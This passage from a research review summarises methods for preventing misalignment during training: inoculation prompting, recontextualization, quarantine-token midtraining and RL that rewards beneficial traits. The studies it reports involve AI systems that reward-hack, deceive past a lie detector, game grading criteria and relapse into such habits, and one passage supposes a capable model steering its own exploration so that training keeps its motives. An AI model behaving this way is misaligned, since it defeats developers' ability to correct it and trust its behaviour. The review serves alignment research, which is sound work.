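The advantage shrank with more fine-tuning. On Qwen3-32B, many demonstrations with written reasoning worked about as well as documents followed by demonstrations, and misalignment was near zero in both cases. Li and colleagues say the method might add little when developers use a lot of compute for reasoning training, although the evaluation had become too easy to reveal a difference. They used fine-tuning throughout, so the result doesn't show what would happen under RL.

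Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* adapted the method to Gemini 3 Flash. The team trained the model on documents about Gemini having certain traits, then on chats in which it displayed them. The chat training instilled the traits robustly, including in situations unlike the training data.

### When a behaviour fades and comes back

Anthropic had earlier studied documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. Training on documents that presented hacking as normal made a model more likely to hack, and later training reduced the effect. But a behaviour that has faded may still be easy to bring back.

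In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained models in three stages of SFT. They trained the models to behave safely, reversed that training until safety had fallen to about its original level, then trained them to behave safely again. Models that had spent longer on the first stage learned faster in the third, even though all of them began that stage with similar safety scores. The researchers call this the rehearsal priming effect.

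The effect also worked in the opposite direction. When the researchers made a model misaligned, corrected it, and then exposed it to the misaligned data again, the bad behaviour returned quickly. A hacking model that a developer has corrected may therefore behave well but relapse after only a few more bad examples.

When alignment training was reversed, scores for the trained behaviour soon returned to their original level, however long the alignment training had lasted. But models that had learned safety from diverse replies lost it more slowly than those that had learned it from fixed templates, even when the later training was on ordinary instructions unrelated to safety.

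The mathematics behind this is similar to that of competing correct answers under RL. Let *a* be the share of replies that are aligned, pᵢ the probability of next token *i* in an aligned reply, and nᵢ its probability in a misaligned one. If an update on one token has no effect on the others, the model's own tendency to push alignment up or down during SFT is proportional to

−a Σᵢ pᵢ² + (1 − a) Σᵢ nᵢ²

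Suppose 90% of replies are aligned and always begin with the same word, while misaligned replies begin with any of ten equally common words. The expression equals −0.89. If the aligned replies also began with any of ten equally common words, the expression would equal −0.08. In this simplified case, the narrow habit of always opening with the same word therefore meets about eleven times as much resistance.

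Huang and colleagues observed both effects in SFT with limited data on models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, and they leave other training methods for future work. If RL behaved similarly, a model that lost some of its alignment during RL could recover it faster because of its early training. But if the model had learned to hack early in the run, that habit could also return faster.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

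Developers can also act during training, by changing which motive is reinforced when a behaviour is rewarded. *Inoculation prompting* does this by asking for the unwanted behaviour. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, give the example of training data containing code written to cheat on tests. The developer adds an instruction such as "hard-code the solution to pass the tests" to the training prompts, then leaves it out when people use the model.

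The hidden-disposition model offers one explanation of why this could work. Consider an invented policy with a helpful disposition and a cheating one.

| Disposition | Weight | Hacks when not asked | Hacks when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 90% | 1% | 90% |
| Cheating | 10% | 50% | 90% |

If the model hacks without being asked, Bayes' rule gives an 85% chance that the cheating disposition was responsible. That is far above its weight of 10%, so rewarding the hack strengthens that disposition. If the prompt asked for the hack, both dispositions would have complied equally often, so the chance stays at 10% and rewarding the hack leaves the weights unchanged.

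An inoculation prompt doesn't stop the model from earning the reward. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* considers this an advantage, because RL keeps working against a method that blocks a high-reward behaviour, but works less against one that changes the motive behind the behaviour. The post cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to hack in production RL environments also became misaligned on other tests. Inoculation prompts changed this broader misalignment even when behaviour in training stayed the same.

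The post also raises doubts about this approach. Training might change what a model writes about its motives without changing what drives its behaviour, much as people can sincerely give flattering explanations for selfish acts. A capable model might also control its own exploration, producing high-reward answers that express certain motives so that training preserves them.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues found in *Don't Inoculate Everything* that using the same inoculation prompt on every example can create backdoors, where other prompts bring out the bad behaviour without asking for it. It can also weaken the desired behaviour under ordinary prompts. They propose a stratified version of the method to reduce both problems.

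### Changing the prompt between sampling and learning

A related method, *recontextualization*, uses one prompt to generate answers and another to learn from them. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025), in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, describe a training step in three parts:

1. The model answers a prompt that discourages the bad behaviour, for instance by asking it to be honest.
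2. The usual reward function scores the answer.
3. The algorithm updates the model as if it had given the answer to a more permissive prompt, such as one asking it to lie.

Training on an honest answer teaches the model to be honest even when the prompt invites a lie, while training on a lie reinforces lying only in response to a prompt that allowed it. The developer can also leave one of the two prompts neutral, as long as the training prompt is the more permissive one.

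Encouraging hacking when generating the answers, then training the model without that encouragement, has the opposite effect. The researchers did this in the earlier experiment, and the model learned to hack even though all the answers were honest.

Azarbal and colleagues tested their method with GRPO and a lie detector that caught 70% of lies. They gave 2 points for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie, then trained a reward model on the resulting preferences. The average lie therefore scored −0.1, but any kind of lie that the detector consistently missed would score 2.

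When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on this reward for about 300 updates, recontextualization reduced deception. It also scored higher than ordinary training with any of the same prompts on a reward that penalised every lie. A KL penalty strong enough to keep the model from learning to deceive also limited its other progress.

Part of this benefit may have come from the algorithm rather than the meaning of the prompts. The researchers later found that changing the prompt interacted with GRPO's clipping and restrained the updates. Their other experiments did not use GRPO. In one, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on the best of 50 answers, as scored by a criterion that was easy to game. Recontextualization made the model game such criteria less than it had before training. A general instruction to overfit to the criteria worked better than naming the specific trick, so a developer may not need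 to predict every hack.

With a detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training led to a deception rate of 4.4%, compared with 6.0% for recontextualization. Recontextualization can therefore make deception slightly more common when the reward is already good.

Recontextualization can also make models worse at following instructions. In the lie-detector experiment, every training prompt asked for a lie, but only about a quarter of the initial answers were deceptive, so the model may have learned to ignore such requests. In an experiment on sycophancy, ordinary training lowered the score on a test of precise instructions from 60.1% to 57.6%, and recontextualized training lowered it to about 55.5%. The method also updates the model on answers that it didn't generate from the training prompt, which could cause problems for algorithms designed for on-policy data. Azarbal and colleagues note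 that long training might erase the difference between the prompts, although they had not seen this happen.

### Teaching a quarantine before training

An inoculation prompt uses associations the model already has. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (September 2026), O'Brien, Young and colleagues tried to create those associations in advance. The paper, from Geodesic and its collaborators, is Geodesic's most direct test since July of whether midtraining can change what a model learns later.

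The team had already found that alignment pretraining did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful data makes a model misbehave much more widely. For the new experiment, they added a token representing a "quarantine" setting to the vocabulary of Nemotron 3 Super's base model. They midtrained the model on 300 million tokens of documents in which AI systems misbehaved inside the quarantine, for research purposes, and behaved well outside it. They mixed in the same amount of ordinary pretraining data to help preserve the model's abilities.

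Next, the researchers taught the model to hold conversations and fine-tuned it on harmful financial, medical and sports advice. The system prompt placed the model in the quarantine during this training, and the researchers removed that prompt for testing. In four of the five versions of the data, the replies also had a harmless style, such as German or Shakespearean English, which the researchers wanted the model to keep.

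| Model | Misaligned on similar questions | Misaligned on other evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine prompt, no midtraining | 49% | 41% |
| Quarantine prompt after midtraining | 21% | 17% |

Both models had a quarantine prompt during the harmful training, so the prompt alone can't explain the improvement. Documents about deception or misuse also helped, though they did not focus on risky advice. The midtrained models kept at least some of the harmless style. The paper also reports reduced misalignment under RL, where the harmless trait was an ability to follow instructions.

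This is some of the clearest evidence that midtraining can change what a model learns from later training. But models trained with ordinary inoculation prompting gave less harmful advice, showed similar misalignment elsewhere and retained the harmless traits better. The results also did not carry over reliably to models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters from the same family. Prompts that resembled the quarantine prompt could bring back misaligned behaviour even without the special token. Before the paper appeared, O'Brien had said the approach was not ready for production.

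In other recent work from the group, Tice, O'Brien and two colleagues pretrained models from scratch without information about subverting oversight. This greatly reduced the models' knowledge of subversion but preserved their general knowledge of machine learning. Having less of this knowledge might make some bad strategies rarer at the start of RL, though it doesn't by itself mean better motives. Geodesic is also comparing pre-RL methods by how well they prevent "proto-training gaming", an early form of acting to satisfy the training process instead of doing the task as intended.

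### Rewarding good behaviour during RL

A developer can also change the reward so that good and bad dispositions no longer receive the same amount. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained two OpenAI models from the same starting point with equal computation. One used only standard RL data. For the other, they replaced 5% of that data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction.

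The second model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations of alignment and benefit, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. In another experiment, the added 5% contained only conversations about health, but the model also improved on tests of deception and of reward hacking in code.

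The hidden-disposition model may explain why a small share of the data could matter. Suppose an aligned and a misaligned disposition earn the same reward on 95% of tasks, but on the other 5% the aligned one earns 1 and the misaligned one earns 0. The average difference in reward is 0.05. If the aligned disposition starts with only 10% of the weight, it reaches half after about 130 units of training time, or 1,300 updates at a learning rate of 0.1. Without those tasks, it would never catch up, because both dispositions would earn the same reward.

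The model trained on beneficial traits also stayed more aligned than the comparison model after later fine-tuning on inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. Jagadeesh and colleagues say further work is needed to find out why.

This approach still depends on aligned and misaligned dispositions producing different behavior on the added tasks. A misaligned disposition that led to the same behavior as the aligned one on those tasks would lose no reward.
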